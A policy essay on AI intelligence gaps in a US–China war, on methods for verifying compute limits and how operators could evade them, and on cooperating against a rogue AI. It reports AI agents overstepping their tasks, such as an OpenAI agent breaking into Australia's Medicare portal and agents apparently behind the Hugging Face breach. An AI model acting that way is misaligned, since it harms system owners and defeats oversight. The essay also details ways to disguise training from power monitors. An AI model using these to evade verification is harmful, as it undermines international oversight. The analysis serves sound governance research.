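In 1946, American intelligence analysts thought a Soviet bomb was likely between 1950 and 1953. The Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* shows that by July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later. According to the National Security Archive, the United States found out because an American aircraft collected radioactive dust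 while flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September.

The analysts had a good clue but trusted the geological surveys more. From late 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was making very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal, for the Soviet Union. The plant was soon shipping 30 tonnes a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tonnes a year. Even the worst case the analysts worked out in June 1947 put the "absolute lower limit" for the first Soviet bomb at January 1950, four months after the real one.

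Western governments also underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. The 1972 convention banning such weapons did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its work under civilian cover after joining. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a violation, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed this explanation for years.

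The size of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Biopreparat, the network he described, employed tens of thousands of people. Satellites could find missile sites but were little help here, because a laboratory looks much the same from above whether it makes vaccines or weapons. AI poses a similar problem, since a data centre is easy to photograph but the photographs don't show what work is done inside.

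### How doubt can use up a lead

This example uses invented numbers to show how missing information affects safety decisions. Suppose a government estimates that its rival is 6 months behind in AI, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far off the estimate is likely to be) of 2 months. Then a war cuts off its information about the rival. The rival may gain or lose ground unseen each quarter, so after *n* quarters the standard deviation is 2√(1 + *n*) months.

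Suppose too that the government's planners guard against the worst 5% of possibilities. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the planners count on a lead of

6 − 1.645 × 2√(1 + *n*) months.

| Quarters without information | Standard deviation (months) | Lead the planners count on (months) | Chance that the rival is ahead |
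|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 4.0 | −0.6 | 6.7% |

After three quarters, the planners must act as if the rival were ahead, although it is still 6 months behind and their best guess has not changed. Suppose the laboratories ask for a two-month pause to fix a safety problem. At the start, the planners could agree and still count on a small lead. After one quarter, the same pause would put them behind in their worst case, so they would probably refuse.

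The rival's planners have the same problem. In their worst case, they are 9.3 months behind at first and 12.6 months behind after three quarters. They also have a growing reason to skip safety work. If either side then notices the other hurrying, its own fears will seem justified.

The result depends on how cautious the planners are. If they guarded against only the worst 10%, they would still count on a lead of 0.9 months after three quarters. The planners are also cautious about only one danger. A government that also planned for the worst 5% of outcomes from rushing an unsafe system might accept the pause.

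Even occasional information would help a great deal. If one reliable look at the rival's programme every two quarters brought the standard deviation back to 2 months, the lead the planners count on would never fall below 0.3 months.

### What outsiders can see of AI now

The United States and China can still learn a lot about each other's AI from open sources. The table lists the main sources and how a war would probably affect them.

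| Source | What it shows | Likely effect of war |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Methods, and who is working on what | Censors could stop new ones; old ones would remain |
| Open-weight models | What a rival's model can do, since anyone can run it | New releases would probably stop; existing copies would remain |
| Chip sales | Roughly how much compute a country can have | Legal exports and their records would end; smuggling and domestic production would still be hard to count |
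| Satellite images of data centres | Their size, power supply and cooling | Companies might stop selling images; governments would keep their own satellites unless the enemy attacked them |
| Staff movement | Which laboratories are growing, and some of their know-how | Travel and hiring between the two countries would almost stop |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, set a lower limit on a rival's ability, because the company that released one can do at least that well. Chip sales set a rough upper limit on how much compute the rival has. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it reported using 2,048 Nvidia chips for the main training run. Outsiders could soon test the model, but they kept arguing about how many chips the company owned.

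War would make both limits less useful. The last open model would go out of date, and analysts would have to allow for more chips they could not count. The range of programmes the rival might have would widen even if the rival had stopped making progress.

The United States would lose its most direct way of measuring Chinese AI, which is to test the many models that Chinese companies release. China would lose different sources, because the leading American companies keep most of their best weights secret but sell access to their models and tell investors how much they spend on data centres. Washington's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed how quickly it could end foreign access. Both governments would then depend heavily on satellites, which cannot show what a data centre is computing or how efficient the software is. Neither can see much of the other's military AI even in peacetime.

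### Can spies make up for lost openness?

The missile gap is the best evidence that states can assess a rival's programme without its cooperation. Satellites and a well-placed spy corrected the American estimates of Soviet missiles. Spying might work even better against AI than against missiles, because a hacker who copied a model's weights could test the model itself.

But the correction came four years after the first Soviet missile test, and in that time the United States lost its best source of intelligence and had to wait for a new one. AI changes much faster than missile forces did.

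Governments may also neglect spying while they have easier sources. A US Senate committee found that the CIA had "relied too heavily on UN inspectors" in Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. After 1998 the agency had no human sources in Iraq reporting on the weapons, according to committee findings published by the Acronym Institute. Senator John Rockefeller complained that the agencies had lost a major source and done nothing to replace it.

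A state that cannot see a rival's programme can end up relying on poor sources. Almost all the American information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts believed him partly because his story matched what they already thought.

Even accurate intelligence may not persuade people. In 1943 the British correctly concluded that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, still wanted more proof. Governments can rarely show their evidence to sceptics at home without exposing the source.

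Spying also informs only the side that does it, whereas in the worked example both governments need to know that the other is not racing ahead. In a war, each would try harder to catch the other's spies and keep out its hackers, and every success would give the enemy's planners more to fear.

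## Verifying limits on AI without trust or access

Satellite images do not show what a data centre is computing, so since 2023 engineers and policy researchers have been designing other checks that should not require trusting the operator or learning its secrets. Tests on single chips and in simulations look promising, but most of the methods need more work before rival governments could rely on them. War makes the problem harder because the state that hosts the data centres can suddenly stop cooperating.

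### What an agreement would have to check

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal that much later work builds on, explains why AI is hard to inspect. Developers use the same hardware to train a useful model and a harmful one, and only the code and data differ. Anyone who holds a trained model's weights can copy them without leaving a trace and run them on consumer hardware.

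Shavit therefore suggested watching the chips during training, when a developer needs hundreds or thousands of them for weeks or months. His system has three parts:

- Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory.
- The developer keeps a record of each training run, so that inspectors can confirm that the snapshots came from a permitted one.
- Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

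*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the task into four questions. Did the operator do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules, for example on safety tests before release? Did the declared data centres also do undeclared work? Are there undeclared data centres, or scattered chips that add up to one? Strong checks on three of these questions cannot make up for a weak check on the fourth, because a cheat would exploit the weak one.

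Inspectors would need to know what the chips had run. Testing a company's public products would not be enough, because a government could use a model privately for cyberattacks or weapons research.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which released the study, describes the ideal as each side proving its compliance without exposing its most important secrets.

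*Verification methods for international AI agreements* offers the most useful way to sort the methods for wartime. It divides them into three groups: national technical means, which need little or no access; methods that need the inspected country's approval; and methods that depend on rules for advanced hardware.

### How long a forbidden training run takes

Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A former US executive order used this figure as its reporting threshold, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note. One country has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 35% of their top speed. Together they do

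100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second,

and they reach 10²⁶ operations in about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days. If each chip and the equipment around it draw 1.4 kW, the site needs about 140 MW. With fewer chips, the run takes longer but is easier to hide.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 33 days |
| 30,000 | 42 MW | 110 days |
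| 10,000 | 14 MW | 331 days |

Utilisation matters too. Baker and colleagues put it at around 50% for much AI training, which would shorten the 33 days to 23.

A five-week gap in monitoring could hide an entire five-week training run, though not the data center, which satellites would probably have photographed during construction. Inspectors have been absent from Iran's bombed nuclear sites for about 17 months, long enough for more than a dozen such runs.

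### Counting the chips

In a chip register, the manufacturer records each chip's serial number and first buyer, and owners report every later sale or move until the chip is destroyed. Inspectors then check a random sample of the registered chips. If 1% of the chips are missing, checking 300 gives about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

The register would have to cover Chinese factories as well as American designs, since China makes some AI chips itself. Older chips are another weakness. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of them, many without the security features his system needs, and that governments might not be able to find them all. Customs records could fill some of the gaps, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes ways to use them to trace chips through intermediary countries.

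Chips can also help show where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer, unless the operator steals the key and answers from another machine.

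Manufacturers could add this check through a firmware update, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. *5G CATS* (2026) calls timed replies the state of the art, but notes that they only report whether a chip is in the permitted region and that someone else has to act on the result.

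### Satellites and power meters

Infrared cameras on satellites can also detect the heat from data centres. Baker and colleagues still treat satellites as a supplement to other methods, because a state could put a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of facility.

A power meter gives more information about the work inside a data center. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Power use rises and falls with this cycle. It doesn't follow a regular cycle like this when chips are answering users' questions.

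*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks the rhythm of training in a datacentre's power use, even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs that operators were not trying to hide, and raised a false alarm in 1% of other cases. The meter only has to take two readings a second.

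They then tried eight ways of hiding training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the software still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, this method needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If that held at full scale, the 33-day run would take between 64 and 121 days.

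These figures come from a mathematical model of a data centre, not from recordings of a real one. Other computing work with a similar cycle could cause false alarms.

The evidence from real hardware covers a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, normal AI use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on.

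The researchers also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. After training on examples of the other disguises, the software caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The hardest disguise made small changes to a few of the model's weights between long stretches of ordinary use. The software caught this one 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% once they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights. Another single-chip experiment, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), compares recordings with the operator's declaration but does not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

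Measuring how much work the chips did is harder than recognising training. An operation has no fixed energy cost, because the cost depends on the chip's voltage, the format of the numbers and even their values. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much hidden work an honest-looking energy bill could cover:

hidden work ≤ (declared work × range in its cost per operation + slack in overhead energy) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation.

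Suppose declared work fills half of a data centre's capacity and uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, while the least energy-intensive hidden work uses 0.8. Ignoring overhead, the operator could hide work that takes up 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or a quarter, of the site's capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

When Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case for hidden work was 1.16 times the declared capacity. It can exceed the declared capacity because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes twice as fast. Under the strictest extra conditions, such as letting inspectors repeat the declared work with the same settings, the limit fell to 0.059 times. Even then, the 100,000-chip site could in theory hide 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months. The A100 is an older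 chip, and the limit is the most hidden work that a meter cannot rule out, so a real cheat might manage less.

### Sensors on data-centre networks

Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data. A network tap, a device on the cables between them, could copy a random sample of this traffic for inspectors to compare with the declared work. The most thorough version would have to read every link between chips, and Baker and colleagues warn that this would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced proprietary hardware. Encryption would block the method unless the operator shared its keys.

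A simpler design puts the device where the data centre connects to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that turns all incoming and outgoing traffic into short, time-stamped digital fingerprints, which do not reveal the data itself. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work produces matching traffic. A run that kept its data and results inside the building would probably be harder to catch this way.

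### Devices built into chips

Chips could record their own work, which would give inspectors the most detailed evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that each create their own pair of digital keys, so that inspectors can check which chip a report came from. Secure boot, a feature many chips already have, lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then log what the chip runs.

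Some of this technology is in use. Nvidia offers a service that confirms which firmware a chip is running, and the UK AI Security Institute has used protected computing in a pilot with Anthropic. Such features let two parties test a model together without showing each other the model or the questions. But Kimpson and colleagues noted in November 2026 that reliable monitoring firmware, which could prove to outsiders that nobody had altered it, did not yet exist.

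Chip security also has a poor record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student broke the security module in Intel chips with a laptop in 2020. A hardware flaw may require replacing the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side would also have to trust chips that the other might have designed or made.

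A chip could go beyond reporting and slow itself down unless it regularly receives a new digital licence. This would keep working after inspectors had left, because chips without a licence would become useless. But few governments would accept it, because it would also let a rival disable their data centres in a war. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version where the host issues the licences itself and inspectors can see only the requests.

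### Re-running part of a declared run

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. Inspectors can use these checkpoints to test whether a declared run really took place:

1. The operator stores each checkpoint, along with the data and code that it used to get to the next one.
2. Inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. A separate group of trusted chips repeats the training between each pair.
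4. Inspectors compare the results with the operator's checkpoints.

Both sides would guard the trusted chips. The inspecting country would supply and operate them, while the host would control everything that left the room, so that the inspectors learned little more than a pass or fail result.

If an operator invented 5% of the 10,000 segments in a 10²⁶-operation training run, repeating 50 random segments would have a 92% chance of hitting at least one false segment. This would take 0.5% of the original compute, or about 17 days on 1,000 chips at the same utilisation. But if the operator joined genuine pieces of different runs and left only two false joins, the chance would fall to 1%. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as checking that the model has memorised data it was just trained on. Researchers have done only limited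 experiments with these defences.

Even an honest operator's results may not exactly match an inspector's rerun. Computers round off numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a busy system may add numbers in a different order each time. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these differences can accumulate over a long run. *DiFR* (2025) describes how special software can make a finished model's answers match exactly on the same kind of hardware. On different hardware, inspectors need statistical tests that allow for small differences.

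Inspectors could check a model in use in the same way, by regenerating a sample of its answers to confirm that the declared model produced them. The method only tests work the operator has declared, so an operator might overstate how much compute that work needed and secretly use the difference.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Human inspectors would support most of these methods. They would compare chips with the register, look for damage to seals on the sensors, and check during construction that a data centre had no hidden rooms. The host's staff would accompany them, as they do in nuclear inspections.

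Employees may know things that inspectors cannot see. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant staff regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, where each would check declarations about their own work. Because all of them would go, the employer could not tell who had reported something.

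Relying on whistleblowers to report violations needs almost no new technology and has precedents in other fields. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to people who had reported financial wrongdoing. But a government could limit a secret project to a few loyal people, and developers will need fewer people if AI takes over more of the engineering.

### What exists only on paper

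Published tests and designs put the methods at very different stages.

| Stage | Methods |
|---|---|
| In use, for this or similar purposes | Satellites, inspections, interviews, whistleblower programmes |
| Possible soon with existing chips | Location checks by timed reply |
| Tested on individual chips | Recognising training from a current probe; limiting hidden work from power use |
| Tested on simulated data | Recognising training from a data centre's power meter |
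| Tested in part | Re-running declared work; protected joint testing |
| Designs only | Shavit's complete system, the gateway device, tamper-proof chips that refuse forbidden work |

An international chip register and a trusted cluster guarded by both sides also remain proposals. They mostly need money and agreement, whereas tamper-proof chips still need major technical advances.

### Five things that could happen in a war

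Nobody has used these methods in a war, so the grades below are inferred from what each method needs to keep working. "Holds" means the method still gives useful evidence, and "lost" means it no longer does.

| Method | Inspectors expelled | Data links cut | Site bombed | Sensor suspected of guiding attacks | Chips seized by the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Weaker: no spot checks | Weaker: no updates | Weaker: losses uncertain | Weaker: owners stop giving locations | Lost: chips move unrecorded |
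| Location checks | Hold | Lost | Weaker: silence is ambiguous | Lost: host blocks them | Lost: chips go offline |
| Satellites | Hold | Hold | Hold: they show damage | Hold, unless the host attacks them | Weaker: chips may leave known sites |
| Power meters | Weaker: readings wait on site | Hold, if inspectors read them on site | Lost | Lost: host removes them | Lost, unless the state leaves them running |
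| Network sensors | Weaker: records wait on site | Hold, if inspectors read them on site | Lost | Lost: host removes them | Lost, unless the state leaves them running |
| Devices in chips | Weaker: logs wait in storage | Weaker: logs wait in storage | Lost with the chips | Weaker: host blocks reports | Lost: state engineers can tamper freely |
| Re-running samples | Weaker: only on records sent abroad | Weaker: only on site | Lost, if the records burn | Holds: needs no live sensor | Lost: declarations stop |
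| Inspectors | Lost | Weaker: reports arrive late | Lost, at least until it is safe | Lost: host expels them | Lost: site becomes military |
| Whistleblowers | Weaker: no safe place to report | Weaker: no quick contact | Weaker: staff scatter | Weaker: host treats them as spies | Weaker: few, vetted staff |

Satellites are the best way to verify limits on AI when countries lack trust or access, but the methods that can identify a forbidden training run mostly depend on equipment inside the monitored country's buildings or on its records.

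How engineers set up the sensors could greatly affect how much data survives a loss of contact. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping meters off the internet and having inspectors read the stored data on site, under supervision. Cutting the country's data links would then not affect the readings. Inspectors who had to leave for five weeks could recover the whole record when they returned, provided the host had left the sealed meters running. A missing or broken meter would not prove that the host had cheated, but it would show inspectors which data centre to ask about. A meter that sent its readings abroad would give quicker warnings, but losing the connection would interrupt its record.

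Keeping sensors offline also helps to answer the charge that monitoring guides attackers, which Iran has made about nuclear inspections. Live power readings could show an enemy which data centres were busiest and whether a strike had worked. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use a list of declared data centres to choose targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The comparison is limited because both countries put many of their missiles in hardened silos, whereas a data centre is an ordinary industrial building that depends on power lines and cooling.

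Sensors can also reveal trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers worked out a model's structure from the physical signals chips give off. The host could reduce this risk by inspecting the devices and limiting what data leaves the site. But in a war, it would have less time for these checks and more reason to suspect spying.

State seizure may be the most damaging event because it could happen without an attack. A government that took over its companies' chips for military work could end the declarations, staff visits and inspections at once. Its engineers could then study the monitoring devices for as long as they liked.

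### Objections to verification

Critics can argue that a determined state would build a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues reply that hiding one takes more contractors and staff, any of whom might talk, and that a chip register would reveal the missing chips. This reply is stronger for a new site that needs 100,000 chips than for one filled with older chips that nobody registered.

A state could also spread a run over smaller sites. Ten sites of 10,000 chips would each draw only 14 MW, and together they could in principle finish the 10²⁶-operation run in 33 days if the connections between them did not slow the work. Baker and colleagues accept that this would be hard to detect with satellites and site inspections, but they expect registers and whistleblowers to remain useful because a scattered network still needs many chips and people. None of these methods would reliably cover models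 that need only a few chips. Shavit deliberately excluded such models because he considered monitoring personal computers an unacceptable intrusion.

Tampering is a problem for every device. Sealed cases, surprise inspections and taking apart random samples can make tampering riskier for a cheater, and using several independent methods would force the cheater to defeat all of them. But these defences could fail together if relations broke down, because inspectors need access to check seals, visit sites and collect samples.

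Algorithmic progress is the hardest objection to answer. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a limit of 10²⁶ operations will gradually allow more dangerous models. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, the 33-day run would take about eight days after two years, and a much shorter gap in inspections would hide it. Baker and colleagues concede that verification probably cannot hold back a particular ability forever. They see its purpose as monitoring the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build similar ones. A long war that kept inspectors away could use up much of that time.

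## Whether states at war could contain a rogue AI together

A rogue AI, meaning an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it, could spread to an enemy's computers as easily as to an ally's. Two governments at war might then need each other's help within days, after inspectors had left and sensors had stopped reporting. This has never happened, so the evidence comes from exercises in which people play officials, the speed of real warnings in 2026, and a few truces that let enemies work together on one narrow problem.

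### What players decided in the exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant exercise, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as the senior officials advising an American president. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are still spreading worldwide.

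The players could not settle on a response until they knew the cause. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. Some steps made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

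Once they knew about the agents, players in all four runs said that cooperation with China would be vital and that a back channel prepared in advance would help. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications they would need.

The exercise shows that Americans in these roles would want to call Beijing, but it is not evidence of how Beijing would respond. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. The scenario began in peacetime, and after one game week the organisers told the players the true cause, which nobody would tell them in a war.

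*Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran for people from industry, academia and other think tanks. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. Such an exercise can show which signals are easy to misread, but not how officials in Beijing would read them.

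*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 serving senior policymakers. The scenario involved criminals misusing a government-backed model, so the exercises tested cooperation against misuse rather than against a rogue AI. The officials had no threshold for declaring a crisis and spent time debating what they were facing. They found international negotiations too slow, and discussed whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or also with potential adversaries.

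*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes something like a circuit breaker for accidents and escalating measures for an AI that deliberately resists control. The framework leaves out detection and verification, where the RAND players got stuck.

### How long warnings took in 2026

An OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath using documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

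| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| From that record to an email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Total | | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs. It attributed the delay that followed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the company then wrote to a mailbox for public tips, which staff checked once a day and which also received hoaxes.

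Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Two days later, Australia's signals intelligence agency helped schedule a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for five days after that. Meanwhile, officials worried that OpenAI would publish the story first.

These delays probably overstate how slowly governments would react to a disaster, because the agency rated the breach as low impact and the message went from a company to an agency, not between governments. But Australia and the United States are allies and, unlike states at war, had little reason to suspect a trick.

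The July break-in at Hugging Face caused more alarm, but it also took time to find out who was responsible. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. If the attack had happened during a war, the enemy state would have been an obvious suspect that week.

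### Agents on both sides of a blockade

Suppose China has blockaded Taiwan and American and Chinese warships have exchanged fire. AI agents escape from an American company, spread through servers in both countries, and shut down hospitals and ports. The table follows the two governments through five steps. The faster times are guesses that assume willing, well-prepared governments, and the slower ones come from real events.

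| Step | What a government must reveal | Who could refuse | If all goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Company logs, to its own officials | A company that fears a shutdown order | Hours | 54 days, as at OpenAI |
| Warning | That it has lost control, and which systems are at risk | Leaders afraid of looking weak, or a duty officer who won't answer | Minutes | 38 days, as with Medicare |
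| Convincing | Logs, copies of the agents and damage at home | Intelligence agencies on either side | Days | Never, as with the 2023 balloon |
| Acting | Which data centres it will disconnect, and when | The armed forces that use them | Hours, if each side acts at home | 12 weeks, as with the Black Sea grain deal |
| Confirming | Records from cleaned servers | Both militaries, for secret networks | Weeks | Never |

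If AI agents escaped from an American company and closed ports, China might notice the closures before the company noticed the agents were missing. Experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue warn that if an AI system interfered with nuclear command networks, the two countries could have only minutes to decide whether they were under attack, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in the dialogue, proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. Officials could use it to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option would allow the fastest warning, because a government could send it before knowing the cause.

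A warning alone would not convince an enemy. Suppose Chinese officials start by thinking there is a 90% chance that the intrusion is an American attack. Washington would send a message calling it an accident in 80% of real accidents, but also in 30% of attacks, to delay retaliation. After the message, the chance that it was an accident is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 23%.

In calmer times, if the officials had initially put the chance of an attack at 30%, the same message would have raised their estimate of the chance of an accident to 86%.

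Washington could make a stronger case by proving that the agents were also damaging its own hospitals and military suppliers. If Beijing expected to see such damage in 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, its wartime estimate of the probability of an accident would rise from 23% to 73%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why evidence that is harmful to reveal persuades an enemy more than reassurance does. The evidence would also show Beijing which American systems were failing during a blockade, so American commanders would have a strong reason to withhold it.

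Acting against a rogue AI needs less trust, because each government can disconnect its own servers without the other's permission. Each can also do much of the preparation on its own. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights and stronger safety practices among developers.

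If only one country removes the rogue AI agents from its servers, they can return from the other's. Disconnecting networks may look like preparation for a strike, so each side would need to announce its plans. The armed forces might refuse to disconnect the affected data centres if they relied on them to track ships.

If cooperation failed, a government might consider acting alone. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts that one state could in principle use quickly: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. The pulse would normally come from a nuclear explosion far above the ground, so launching the weapon during a blockade could look like the start of a nuclear war unless the enemy had received a warning it believed.

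Confirming that every copy of the AI was gone would be the weakest step. Neither military would let the other search its secret networks, and one surviving copy could start the problem again. Each government would probably have to watch for new intrusions and treat a long quiet period as success, even though the agents might only be inactive.

### Truces for vaccines, grain and power lines

Enemies have sometimes stopped or limited fighting to deal with a shared problem. In 1985, El Salvador's government and the FMLN guerrillas observed three one-day truces so that health workers could vaccinate children. UNICEF and the Catholic Church mediated. The campaign reached roughly 250,000 children that year, and similar truces followed every year until the war ended in 1992.

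In March 1995 former US president Jimmy Carter persuaded Sudan's government and southern rebels to accept a two-month ceasefire, which they extended to almost six months. During the ceasefire, health workers handed out cloth filters to protect people from Guinea worm, a parasite they catch from drinking water, and vaccinated children against other diseases.

Russia and Ukraine agreed to the Black Sea grain deal in July 2022, about three months after UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised the idea in Moscow and Kyiv. Each signed a separate copy with Turkey and the UN, so neither had to sign an agreement with its enemy. Inspectors from all four parties checked ships near Istanbul, and the ships carried almost 33 million tonnes of food out of Ukraine.

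Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa the day after the Black Sea grain deal was signed in July 2022, but the deal survived. That autumn Russia suspended its participation for four days after a drone attack on its fleet at Sevastopol. It left for good in July 2023, complaining that sanctions still obstructed its own food and fertiliser exports.

The truces at Zaporizhzhia are the best test of how quickly states at war can cooperate. Fighting cut the plant's last external power line on 20 August 2026, leaving it dependent on diesel generators to run its cooling pumps. According to World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026), a truce began on the weekend of 5 September, more than two weeks later, when the plant had little more than a week of diesel left. IAEA staff watched workers clear mines and repair the line.

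An earlier truce, in June, took longer to arrange. Fighting had put the main 750 kV line out of action more than two months before, according to Dovhaniuk's *A local ceasefire has begun at ZNPP to repair a power transmission line*. The Russian news site Mail.ru quotes Grossi as describing several weeks of delicate and complex negotiations. Workers finished the repairs by 26 June, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA says repairs completed on key power line at Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant* (2026), but in September the line was still unusable because of damage at a substation.

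The repairs did not last either. On 25 November the plant lost the line that workers had fixed in September and fell back on its generators for the 28th time in the war. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the agency was trying to arrange a ninth truce. Both governments have repeatedly agreed to repairs but have not agreed to stop the attacks that make them necessary.

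| Case | Visible harm | Go-between | Narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador, from 1985 | Children dying of preventable diseases | UNICEF and the Church | Vaccination on set days |
| Sudan, 1995 | Guinea worm in the villages | Jimmy Carter | Filters and health visits |
| Black Sea, 2022–23 | Grain stuck in ports and rising food prices | The UN and Turkey | Safe passage for inspected ships |
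| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | A plant running out of diesel | The IAEA | Repairing named power lines |

These cases are only partly comparable to a rogue AI. Officials would see closed hospitals but disagree about the cause, whereas nobody thought Guinea worm was an enemy weapon. No organisation with the IAEA's standing has staff who could examine the agents on behalf of both sides. Cooperation would also be hard to limit to containing the AI if that meant disconnecting computers that were helping to run the blockade. The armies in El Salvador and Sudan gave up a few days or months of fighting, but they did not have to switch off their own equipment.

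Those two truces took place in civil wars, and none of the four involved two nuclear powers. The list also leaves out truces that mediators proposed but never obtained, so it is weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed.

### A common threat or a burden on the enemy?

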